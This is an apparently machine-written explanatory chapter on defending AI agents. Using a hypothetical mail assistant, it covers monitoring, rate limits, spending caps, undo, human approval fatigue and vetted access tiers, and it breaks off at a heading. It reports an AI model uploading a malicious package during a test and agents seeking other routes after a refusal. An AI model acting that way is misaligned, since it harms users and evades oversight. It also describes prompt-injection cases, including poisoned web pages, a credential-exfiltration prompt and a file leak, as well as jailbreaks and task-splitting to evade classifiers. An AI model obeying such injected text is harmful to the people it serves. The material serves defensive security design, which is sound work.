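Noticing a failure often takes far longer than stopping it. The blog post describes how contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks. The January incident went unnoticed until August. Acting faster after discovery would have made almost no difference in either case.

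For some actions, even an immediate alarm comes too late. If the mail assistant makes a payment that the bank cannot recall, the money is lost as soon as the payment goes through. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during one of the tests. The library can remove such a package, but people who have downloaded it keep their copies. The company needs to check actions like these before they run, because monitoring can only prevent a repetition.

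By contrast, if the mail assistant moves messages to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, a daily review is fast enough, provided the folder keeps them for more than a day. For each tool, the company should therefore work out how long it would have to reverse a harmful action and choose a monitor that can respond within that time.

An alarm that comes too late to stop one failure can still help prevent the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff found new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

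### Privacy and cost

The records needed for monitoring are sensitive. The mail assistant's logs would contain contracts, customers' complaints and anything else people had written to the company. Most of those people never agreed to have an AI monitor read their messages. The logs would also be valuable to a thief because they would combine information that the company otherwise keeps in separate systems.

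False alarms add to the intrusion. In the example with a million tool calls, people would examine about 1,000 harmless actions a day, many of them involving private data. The automated second check cuts that to about 10. So a more accurate monitor protects privacy and saves labour, although a machine still reads everything.

Keeping records for longer makes slow attacks easier to find but exposes more data. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and the report suggests that heavily regulated ones may leave. Thirty days of records would be enough to notice a burst of attacks on the mail assistant, but not to find an incident like the one Anthropic discovered in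 its own test transcripts seven months later.

The company could keep the full text of the mail assistant's sessions for a month and a shorter record of tool names, recipients and times for a year. Staff would have to state a reason before opening the full text, and the system would log each time they opened it. If an investigation began two months after a session, the shorter record could still show which files had gone to whom, but probably not which email had caused the assistant to send them.

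Monitoring also uses computing power. In August 2026, TechSpot reported estimates that OpenAI's monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. At that rate, a company that spends $10,000 a month on running its agents would pay another $2,000 to monitor them, before paying anyone to examine the alarms. Checking only a sample of actions costs less, but it is a poor choice for actions where a single miss could be very expensive. The mail assistant's company could reasonably check every payment and every message that carries a file, and sample the rest.

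## Rate limits, spending caps, delays and human approval

A daily limit on the mail assistant's payments works even when nobody notices a hijack. It is a *harm cap*, which software outside the model enforces to limit the damage a fully hijacked agent can do. An *attempt limit* makes a failure less likely by restricting how often an attacker can try. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, or "blast radius". The company reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage has grown with models' abilities and access.

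For the mail assistant, the software could limit attempts by passing on no more than 10 messages a day from any one sender. If each malicious email succeeds 0.5% of the time, an attacker who would have sent 200 in a day has about a 5% chance of a hijack that day instead of 63%. By itself, though, the limit mostly slows the attacker down, since sending 10 messages a day still allows all 200 attempts within 20 days.

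A harm cap could be a rule in the payment program that limits total payouts to $10,000 a day. It doesn't affect the chance of a hijack, but the loss that day can't exceed $10,000, however many emails the attacker needed. The cap's protection also weakens with time, since a hijack that goes unnoticed for a week could cost $70,000. Both limits are much more useful if somebody notices the attack.

### The race between success and detection

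Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of raising an alarm that leads to a block and ends the attack. Let W be the probability that the attacker succeeds before the block. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed, and the attacker can try again with the same chance W as before. Therefore

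W = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)W,

which gives

W = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The table shows the result for two values of p. The higher value, 7.5%, is the attack success rate in the only computer-use scenario where any attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's July tests.

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a block | Attacker succeeds, p = 0.5% | Attacker succeeds, p = 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, with 200 attempts | 63% | Almost 100% |
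| 1% | 33% | 89% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 45% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 14% |

When p is much smaller than d, W is close to p/d, so doubling the detection rate roughly halves the attacker's chance. Even a detector that misses nine failed attempts in ten is therefore valuable against an attacker who needs many tries, though much less so against one who needs only a few.

In an extreme example, an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. With p at 96%, an attacker would nearly always succeed on the first attempt, leaving no failed attempts to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped this attack, because the instruction came from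 the user and nothing about it looked abnormal.

The formula also assumes that the block takes effect immediately. If the attacker can send 100 more emails between the alarm and the block, the 4.8% in the table rises to about 42%. An attempt limit gives the company time to respond. If the limit allows only five more emails before the block, the figure rises to about 7%.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% within 100 adaptive attempts. Stopping an attacker after the first attempt would cut the chance of success at least fiftyfold, unless the attacker had already practised on another copy of the product.

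Blocking senders can also stop legitimate mail. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, the company will block about two innocent senders a day. An attacker who can forge a supplier's address could make the system block that supplier. Holding a suspicious sender's messages for a clerk to review is safer than rejecting them.

### An attacker with many accounts

A block doesn't end the attack if the attacker can open another account. With n accounts, each blocked separately, the chance of at least one success is

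1 − (1 − W)<sup>n</sup>.

With p at 0.5% and 100 accounts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 99% when d is 10% and 63% when d is 50%. Even when d is 50%, each account gets about two attempts before it is blocked, so the attacker makes roughly 200 attempts and the blocks do little to stop the attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a large-scale case of this problem. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods and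 sent requests at coordinated times.

Counting requests by network address is also unreliable. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) considers such a limit for Snowflake, a tool that helps people get around internet censorship. Honest users often have to retry, several people may share one address, and attackers can sometimes fake theirs. The paper suggests requiring some computation for each request, or issuing tokens that allow a limited number of retries.

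*Domijn* (2026) found a related weakness at companies that register web domains. Some of these companies limited guesses at a one-time login code by network address but not by account, so an attacker could keep guessing from another address. The standard for such codes recommends continuing the count of guesses across login sessions, because otherwise an attacker can reset it by starting a new session.

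SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, uses a stronger form of identity, an authenticated credential. Its software counts the sequences submitted under each customer's credential over the previous 24 hours, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025). Its developers still consider auditing, backed by the power to revoke credentials, their main defence against certain abuses.

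A designer should tie limits to something that is hard for an attacker to replace. With p at 0.5%, an attacker needs about 21 accounts on average for one success when d is 10%, and about 100 when d is 50%. Needing that many accounts is a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified business, but not if it requires only a free email address. The mail assistant's company could make all first-time senders share one daily allowance, and have an agent without payment or file tools read any messages beyond it. An attacker could still use up the allowance with junk, but this would only slow replies to new correspondents.

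### One poisoned page read by many agents

Per-account limits don't stop an attacker who publishes one web page and waits for agents to read it. If 10,000 agents each read the page once and 0.5% obey it, the attacker hijacks 50 agents without targeting any of them twice. If each hijacked agent pays $20, the attacker collects $1,000, while each user's loss stays well below a sensible spending cap.

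Pages like this already exist. The security company Zscaler found websites that impersonated legitimate services and contained hidden instructions for agents, including a payment scam. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. According to SC Media, these were two Llama and two Gemini models, none of them current. This result is a share of the models tested, so it doesn't show how often agents in use would pay.

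The defender can restore the race by counting alarms for each page instead of each account. Suppose one developer runs all 10,000 agents and blocks the page for everyone after the first alarm. The attack doesn't end with its first success, so the relevant figure is the expected number of hijacks before the alarm:

p / ((1 − p)d).

With p at 0.5% and d at 10%, this is about 0.05 hijacks, compared with 50 if nobody blocks the page. If another 1,000 agents read the page before the block takes effect, about five of them will be hijacked.

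A company with one agent can't do this alone, because its agent may read the page only once. Someone with a wider view, such as the model's developer or the operator of a search tool, has to warn the others. Blocking one address may not be enough, so the block should also cover copies of the text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains.

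### Limiting destinations and total outflow

An attacker can spread an attack across many pages and accounts, but the stolen money or data still has to go somewhere. A payment service could limit the total that all agents send to a newly opened account. The 50 hijacked agents would then share one cap instead of having one each. The mail assistant's company could limit how many files go to any new recipient, whichever email prompted the request.

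The limit should apply to whoever receives the data, since a web address may serve many customers. Claude Cowork leaked files to an attacker's account at Anthropic's web address, which the product has to be able to reach. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The company now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

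A cap on *total outflow* covers everything that leaves by any route. For payments, the program should subtract each amount from the day's allowance before sending the money. Otherwise two payments made at the same moment could each fit within the allowance but exceed it together.

Caps on totals suit money better than data. Two false payments of $5,000 do about twice as much harm as one, but the most damaging leak might consist of a single file. A limit of 20 outgoing files a day would prevent the bulk theft of contracts, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending out the payroll file. For a file like that, the company should remove the assistant's access or require approval.

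### Delays and undo

A delay gives monitoring time to work before an action takes effect, but it only helps if someone reviews what is waiting. In the earlier example, a hijacked assistant sent out more than 5,700 files before a log review 16 hours later. If outgoing files had waited 24 hours, the same review could have stopped all of them. Most invoices can wait a day but customers with urgent questions can't, so the company could hold payments and attachments while sending ordinary replies to known addresses at once.

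For some actions, the company can reverse the effects afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

- the system has a complete record of that state
- whoever is responsible for the agent can restore it without another person's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change

An audit log alone may meet only the first condition. Deleting a message after an outsider has received it does not meet the third, because the recipient may already have read it. A refund or correction may compensate for the harm but leaves some of the consequences in place.

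Applied to the mail assistant, the conditions give these results:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a message to another folder | Yes | Keep the message until someone has reviewed the move |
| Changing a customer's record | Yes, if it saved the old version and no outsider has acted on the new one | Save the old version first |
| Paying an invoice | Only if the bank or the recipient returns the money | A delay and a daily cap |
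| Sending a contract to an outsider | No | Approval before it leaves |

Many of the tools that agents use can take irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and found that 203 could change something. They put 115 of these in their least reversible class. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with help from an AI, and rated 67 as less reversible than the draft did and only six as more reversible.

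Restoring a saved copy can also erase a colleague's work if the colleague edited the file after the agent did. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a program that merged the versions preserved later edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

The information needed to undo an action may disappear when the action runs, so the system has to save it beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with three parts: one saves that information, one performs the action, and one can reverse it. Before deleting a database, the tool copies its structure and contents. Emails and payments have no reversing part, so the software delays them until agents with earlier claims have finished. The design is meant to stop agents from interfering with one another, but delaying irreversible actions also helps security. If the mail assistant prepares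 all its drafts and payments before anything leaves the company, a reviewer can examine them together while they are still easy to cancel.

Few agents can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing effects outside the system was rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the earlier state before any destructive action and requiring human approval for irreversible external actions.

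### How often people catch a harmful request

Human approval can fail too, and its failure rate is the share of harmful requests that people approve. The overall approval rate doesn't measure this. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many.

The paid testers in Anthropic's approval study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing manual approval with auto mode. Neither point easily explains why the rate was lower later in sessions. Fatigue is the most likely reason, unless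 the testers who had long sessions were less careful from the start.

Code review shows a similar but weaker pattern. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which could make it reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

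Many users avoid having to approve actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents, and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run a script without showing what the script will do, so a user who approves it hasn't checked the action.

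People do better in a short session with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Even under these favourable conditions, participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked only 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because the actions were different and the session took about 11 minutes.

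### Fewer prompts and better ones

If people stop paying attention because they see too many prompts, showing fewer should help. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets an agent run commands freely within set limits on files and network addresses, and involves the user only when the agent tries to go beyond them. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

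That figure measures interruptions, not whether users examine the remaining prompts more carefully. Even if they became as attentive as the testers were early in a session, they would still approve about five in six dangerous commands. Most of the security benefit probably comes from the limits themselves, which restrict a hijacked agent whether or not anyone is paying attention. The limits also have gaps, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with outgoing network access can still leak any data it can read.

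Yan's experiment tested the effect of fewer prompts more directly. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants still blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than people who were asked about all 18. Another group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions.

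The rules did little because participants rarely used them to decide in advance what to allow. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting a rule may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this, and recruited part of that group separately. The experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, though it is too small and short to show that fewer prompts never help, especially over a full working day.

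Basing approval prompts on whether an action is reversible doesn't necessarily reduce their number. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions under a rule that required approval before an agent that had read data could send anything to an unapproved destination. The rule would have paused all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule, which required approval for every action that changed something, would have paused 18. The two rules produced almost the same number of prompts in 1,209 harmless sessions, 1,904 under the first and 1,895 under the simpler one. The replay doesn't show what a person would have decided at each pause.

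People may pay more attention to a prompt that covers a meaningful decision. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans offer more to disagree about, so the higher rate doesn't prove that people notice more dangers in them, but it shows they don't approve everything by habit. The mail assistant's company could give a clerk one list of the day's payments, with the few unusual ones at the top, instead of a prompt for each payment.

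Purchases are also well suited to human approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that gives agents a token instead of the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), users review the items and the total, then approve with a method such as a fingerprint. The fingerprint stops an agent from approving its own purchase, but a user can still approve without noticing a wrong item. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, which would remove some of these checks.

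For the mail assistant, the payment program should write the approval request, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading one. The request should show the amount, the account on record, the requested account, and whether the bank can recall the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. It warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust, so software that learns from them could grant permissions nobody wanted to give.

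Systems should also limit how many times an agent can ask for approval. Agents often look for another route after a person refuses a request. In Yan's experiment, people who were shown every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. If a hijacked agent could make the same request three times, and each decision were independent, it would get approval nearly 80% of the time. A refusal should therefore apply to later requests for the same payment, however the agent words them.

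The company can measure how often its clerks approve false payment requests by occasionally adding one that the payment program will never carry out, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If the clerks approve eight out of ten, the company should assume that approval stops only about a fifth of such payments, and keep enforcing the supplier list and the daily cap even on payments a clerk has approved.

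## Access tiers for dangerous model abilities

The supplier list, the daily cap and the clerk's approval protect the mail assistant's company from its own agent. They do little when the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, because that user sets up the agent, chooses its tools and approves its requests.

Tool gating doesn't help when the reply itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. It helps somewhat with cyberattacks, since a developer can stop an agent running on its own servers from connecting to other people's systems. But the user can copy the attack code the agent writes and run it elsewhere.

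Many dangerous requests are also ordinary professional ones, so making the model refuse them would block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The right answer to a request for help with such work depends on who is asking, but the request may read the same whoever sends it. Users can describe their job in the prompt, but anyone can type the same description. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

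An *access tier* is a level of model ability that a company opens only to users who have passed a check outside the conversation, such as proof of identity or a review of their employer.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only vetted users can reach it directly. Organisations apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. The November versions have the same arrangement (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

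The check restricts access to considerable abilities. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so many of these attacks would presumably fail against a real user. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons.

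When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a weaker *fallback model* answers instead, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. An honest user gets a notice and a usable answer, and an attacker gets no more than Opus 4.8 would have given anyway. This works only when the classifiers catch the request. Anthropic published no cyberattack scores for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers consistently blocked the test tasks, which would make its results nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Such results would fairly describe what happens when people ask openly, but not what an attacker gets by disguising a request well enough to reach Fable itself.

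Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four grades:

| Grade | Examples | Treatment in Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Often allowed, but a large share blocked as a precaution |
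| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allowed, except for false alarms |

Vetting matters most for the second grade of abilities, which security professionals need for their daily work and Anthropic treats as harmful only if everyone has access to them. The boundaries also change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

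A vetted user needn't get access to every dangerous ability. The biology programme that Anthropic planned in June would follow the principle of least privilege by removing Fable's biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers but keeping the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which any enterprise customer can buy. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for people to review. Customers benefit from the stronger model but can't ask it for an exploit, although a customer with a copy of someone else's code could presumably scan that too.

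### OpenAI's programme for cyber work

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations. OpenAI added more tiers in April. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, members can request a higher tier if they provide further evidence that they are legitimate defenders, and enterprises can request access for a whole team.

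At that time the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further from GPT-5.4 for defensive work. It refuses fewer security requests than the standard model and can analyse compiled software without the source code. So both companies require a check for some work on compiled programs, though Anthropic counts reverse-engineering malware as benign.

The companies differ more in how many people they admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's tiers with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic has since widened its own programmes. In biology, OpenAI describes tighter restrictions than Anthropic does. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select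 institutions that already have a service agreement, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

How the tiers work may also matter. Anthropic changes the classifiers around a single model, so it can adjust one customer's access without training anything. But a setting is easy to get wrong, as Anthropic found when its biological classifiers failed to run on contractors' traffic for almost a year. OpenAI changed the model itself, which takes more work, and anyone who gets hold of the permissive version has a model that is already less likely to refuse.

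Anthropic and OpenAI both want to see what their most trusted users do. The 30-day retention mentioned earlier also covers traffic that reaches Anthropic's strongest models through other companies' cloud services. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit permissive access for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach its models through a third party. A company with strict confidentiality rules may therefore have to choose between privacy and the stronger tier.

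### Why the blocked area grows with ability

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the *safety margin*, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation explains why the margin should grow. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, D the extra damage an attacker could do with Fable's answer instead of the fallback's, and c the cost to an honest user of getting the weaker answer. Letting the request through costs qD on average, and diverting it costs (1 − q)c. Diverting is better when

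q > c / (c + D).

If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as diverting an honest one, the company should divert any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though about 999 in 1,000 requests at that cutoff come from honest people. If a harmful request to the next model would do ten times as much damage, the cutoff falls to about 0.01%. Nobody can measure the damage this precisely, and the classifier will underestimate the risk of a well-disguised request. Still, a more able model will refuse more honest work unless its classifiers also become more accurate.

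When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has a wider margin because it is more capable, but raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. It still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 does.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to requests that the company blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a *minor jailbreak*. A *narrow harmful jailbreak* unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a *universal jailbreak* unlocks a wide range of them.

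### The June jailbreak

The first confirmed jailbreak of Fable 5 had consequences out of proportion to what it unlocked. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded to their report with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

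Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier made the model flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

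The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the system would block techniques that nobody has reported. Even with the known technique, if each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention.

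Other evidence on Fable 5 is mixed. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. As with prompt injection, who does the testing matters more than how many hours it takes. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the safeguards soon after launch, and that Anthropic says the published examples don't prove it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

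### Grading a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious Amazon's finding was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
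- breadth, or how many different tasks and targets it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow technique exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix was possible.

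Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero.

Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less suitable for deciding how much danger is acceptable overall. If every developer excuses an output because competitors' models can produce it too, the baseline rises with each release and nobody is responsible for the total danger. Companies also helped create the scale that would be used to grade their own products, so outside reviewers should be able to check the scores.

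Anthropic says it will start deploying fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe grade, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable. These measures are meant to shorten the time in which a successful jailbreak remains useful, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

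### Honest researchers outside the gate

The most common complaint is that tiers restrict the people with the best reasons to use the model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash at the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery but sent questions about biology and chemistry to an older model. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests. The change mostly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional drug development.

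Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replies that these users were never going to get Mythos, and that without Fable they would have had Opus for all their work instead of about 5% of it. This is a good answer for a programmer who occasionally triggers a classifier, but it offers little to a virologist who may get Opus for close to 100% of their work and may be competing with an approved laboratory.

The remedy is a check that honest people can pass quickly. Anthropic has been setting up its life sciences programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. A freelance security tester or a small laboratory abroad will still find it harder than a large company to prove good faith. The June suspension shows the serious problems that can follow when a government asks for a check that the developer can't perform.

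### Stolen accounts, insiders and divided tasks

Vetting an applicant doesn't establish who will be using the account a month later. If 1% of approved accounts fall into the wrong hands each year, through theft or a dishonest employee, a company with 40 accounts has about a 33% chance of at least one case a year. With 3,000 accounts, it should expect about 30. A company running a programme as large as OpenAI's therefore has to assume that some of its trusted users are attackers, as does one running a small programme whose members each have hundreds of staff.

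Vetting still helps because it makes each account harder to replace and lets investigators identify its holder. The developer can combine it with the account-level monitoring described earlier and withdraw access when behaviour changes. This is the practical reason to keep records of the highest tier, where one misuse could do the most damage.

An attacker can also use a trusted user's access without stealing anything. If a vetted company's Mythos agent reads a malicious web page and follows its instructions, the attacker is directing a model with fewer safeguards. This risk is realistic because Mythos 5 was much easier to hijack in the browser than Opus 5 in Anthropic's July tests. Vetted users therefore need the tool and data limits from the earlier sections more than other users do.

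An attacker can evade the check by dividing a harmful task into parts that look harmless. The benign grade includes debugging and network administration advice, which intruders also need. An attacker could do most of the work with an ordinary model and ask Fable for help only with the hardest step, presenting it as a bug in an unrelated program. A wider margin catches some of these requests. Anthropic also trains its cyber classifiers mainly on long agent tasks, where more of the plan is visible, and can compare requests in the traffic it retains. These measures work poorly against someone who splits the task across several accounts and several companies' models, because no single developer has all the parts.

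### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model itself, so people can run it on their own computers. The developer can't check those users, log their requests or withdraw their access, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Access tiers therefore restrict only the abilities that the best closed models have and the best open ones lack. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable's output in the Amazon case, is an open-weight model.

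This objection means that tiers can achieve less, but they are still useful. If open models reach the same ability some months later, defenders with early access have those months to find and repair vulnerabilities. That was the purpose of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain critical software. The advantage lasts only if defenders use the time, and it is smaller in biology, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can.

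Competitors can also shorten the delay by training their own models on a closed model's answers. Anthropic has Fable fall back to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects this, because the copied abilities could end up in a model released without safeguards.

Once open models have a dangerous ability, restricting it in closed models inconveniences honest users and no longer hinders attackers. Anthropic already applies this reasoning to vulnerabilities. It tries to block Fable from finding those that other widely available models can't find, and sees a benefit in letting Fable find the rest. A developer that uses tiers should therefore review them whenever a strong open model appears, and give everyone access to any ability that model already has.

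## Setting permissions from a failure rate

A developer that restricts a dangerous ability to vetted users weighs possible harm against useful work, as does a company whenever it gives an agent a tool. The mail assistant's company has measured how often the assistant obeys planted instructions, and must now decide whether to let it pay invoices by itself and, if so, up to what amount.

One way to decide is to convert the failure rate into money:

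yearly loss = attacks met × residual rate × loss per hijack.

The *attacks met* are the malicious messages that the agent reads in a year. The *residual rate* is the share of them that succeed with all safeguards switched on. The company grants the permission only if the yearly loss is within a budget. It should set the budget before anyone sees the loss, so that nobody can choose a budget to fit it.

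*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of a failure, the rate of events over time and the expected severity as separate measures. Developers publish at most the first. The other two depend on who writes to the company and what its agent can reach, so the company has to estimate them itself. *SoK* proposes a similar measure, the expected monetary loss over a fixed period given a specified attacker, and recommends reporting the worst case as well.

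### The mail assistant's payments

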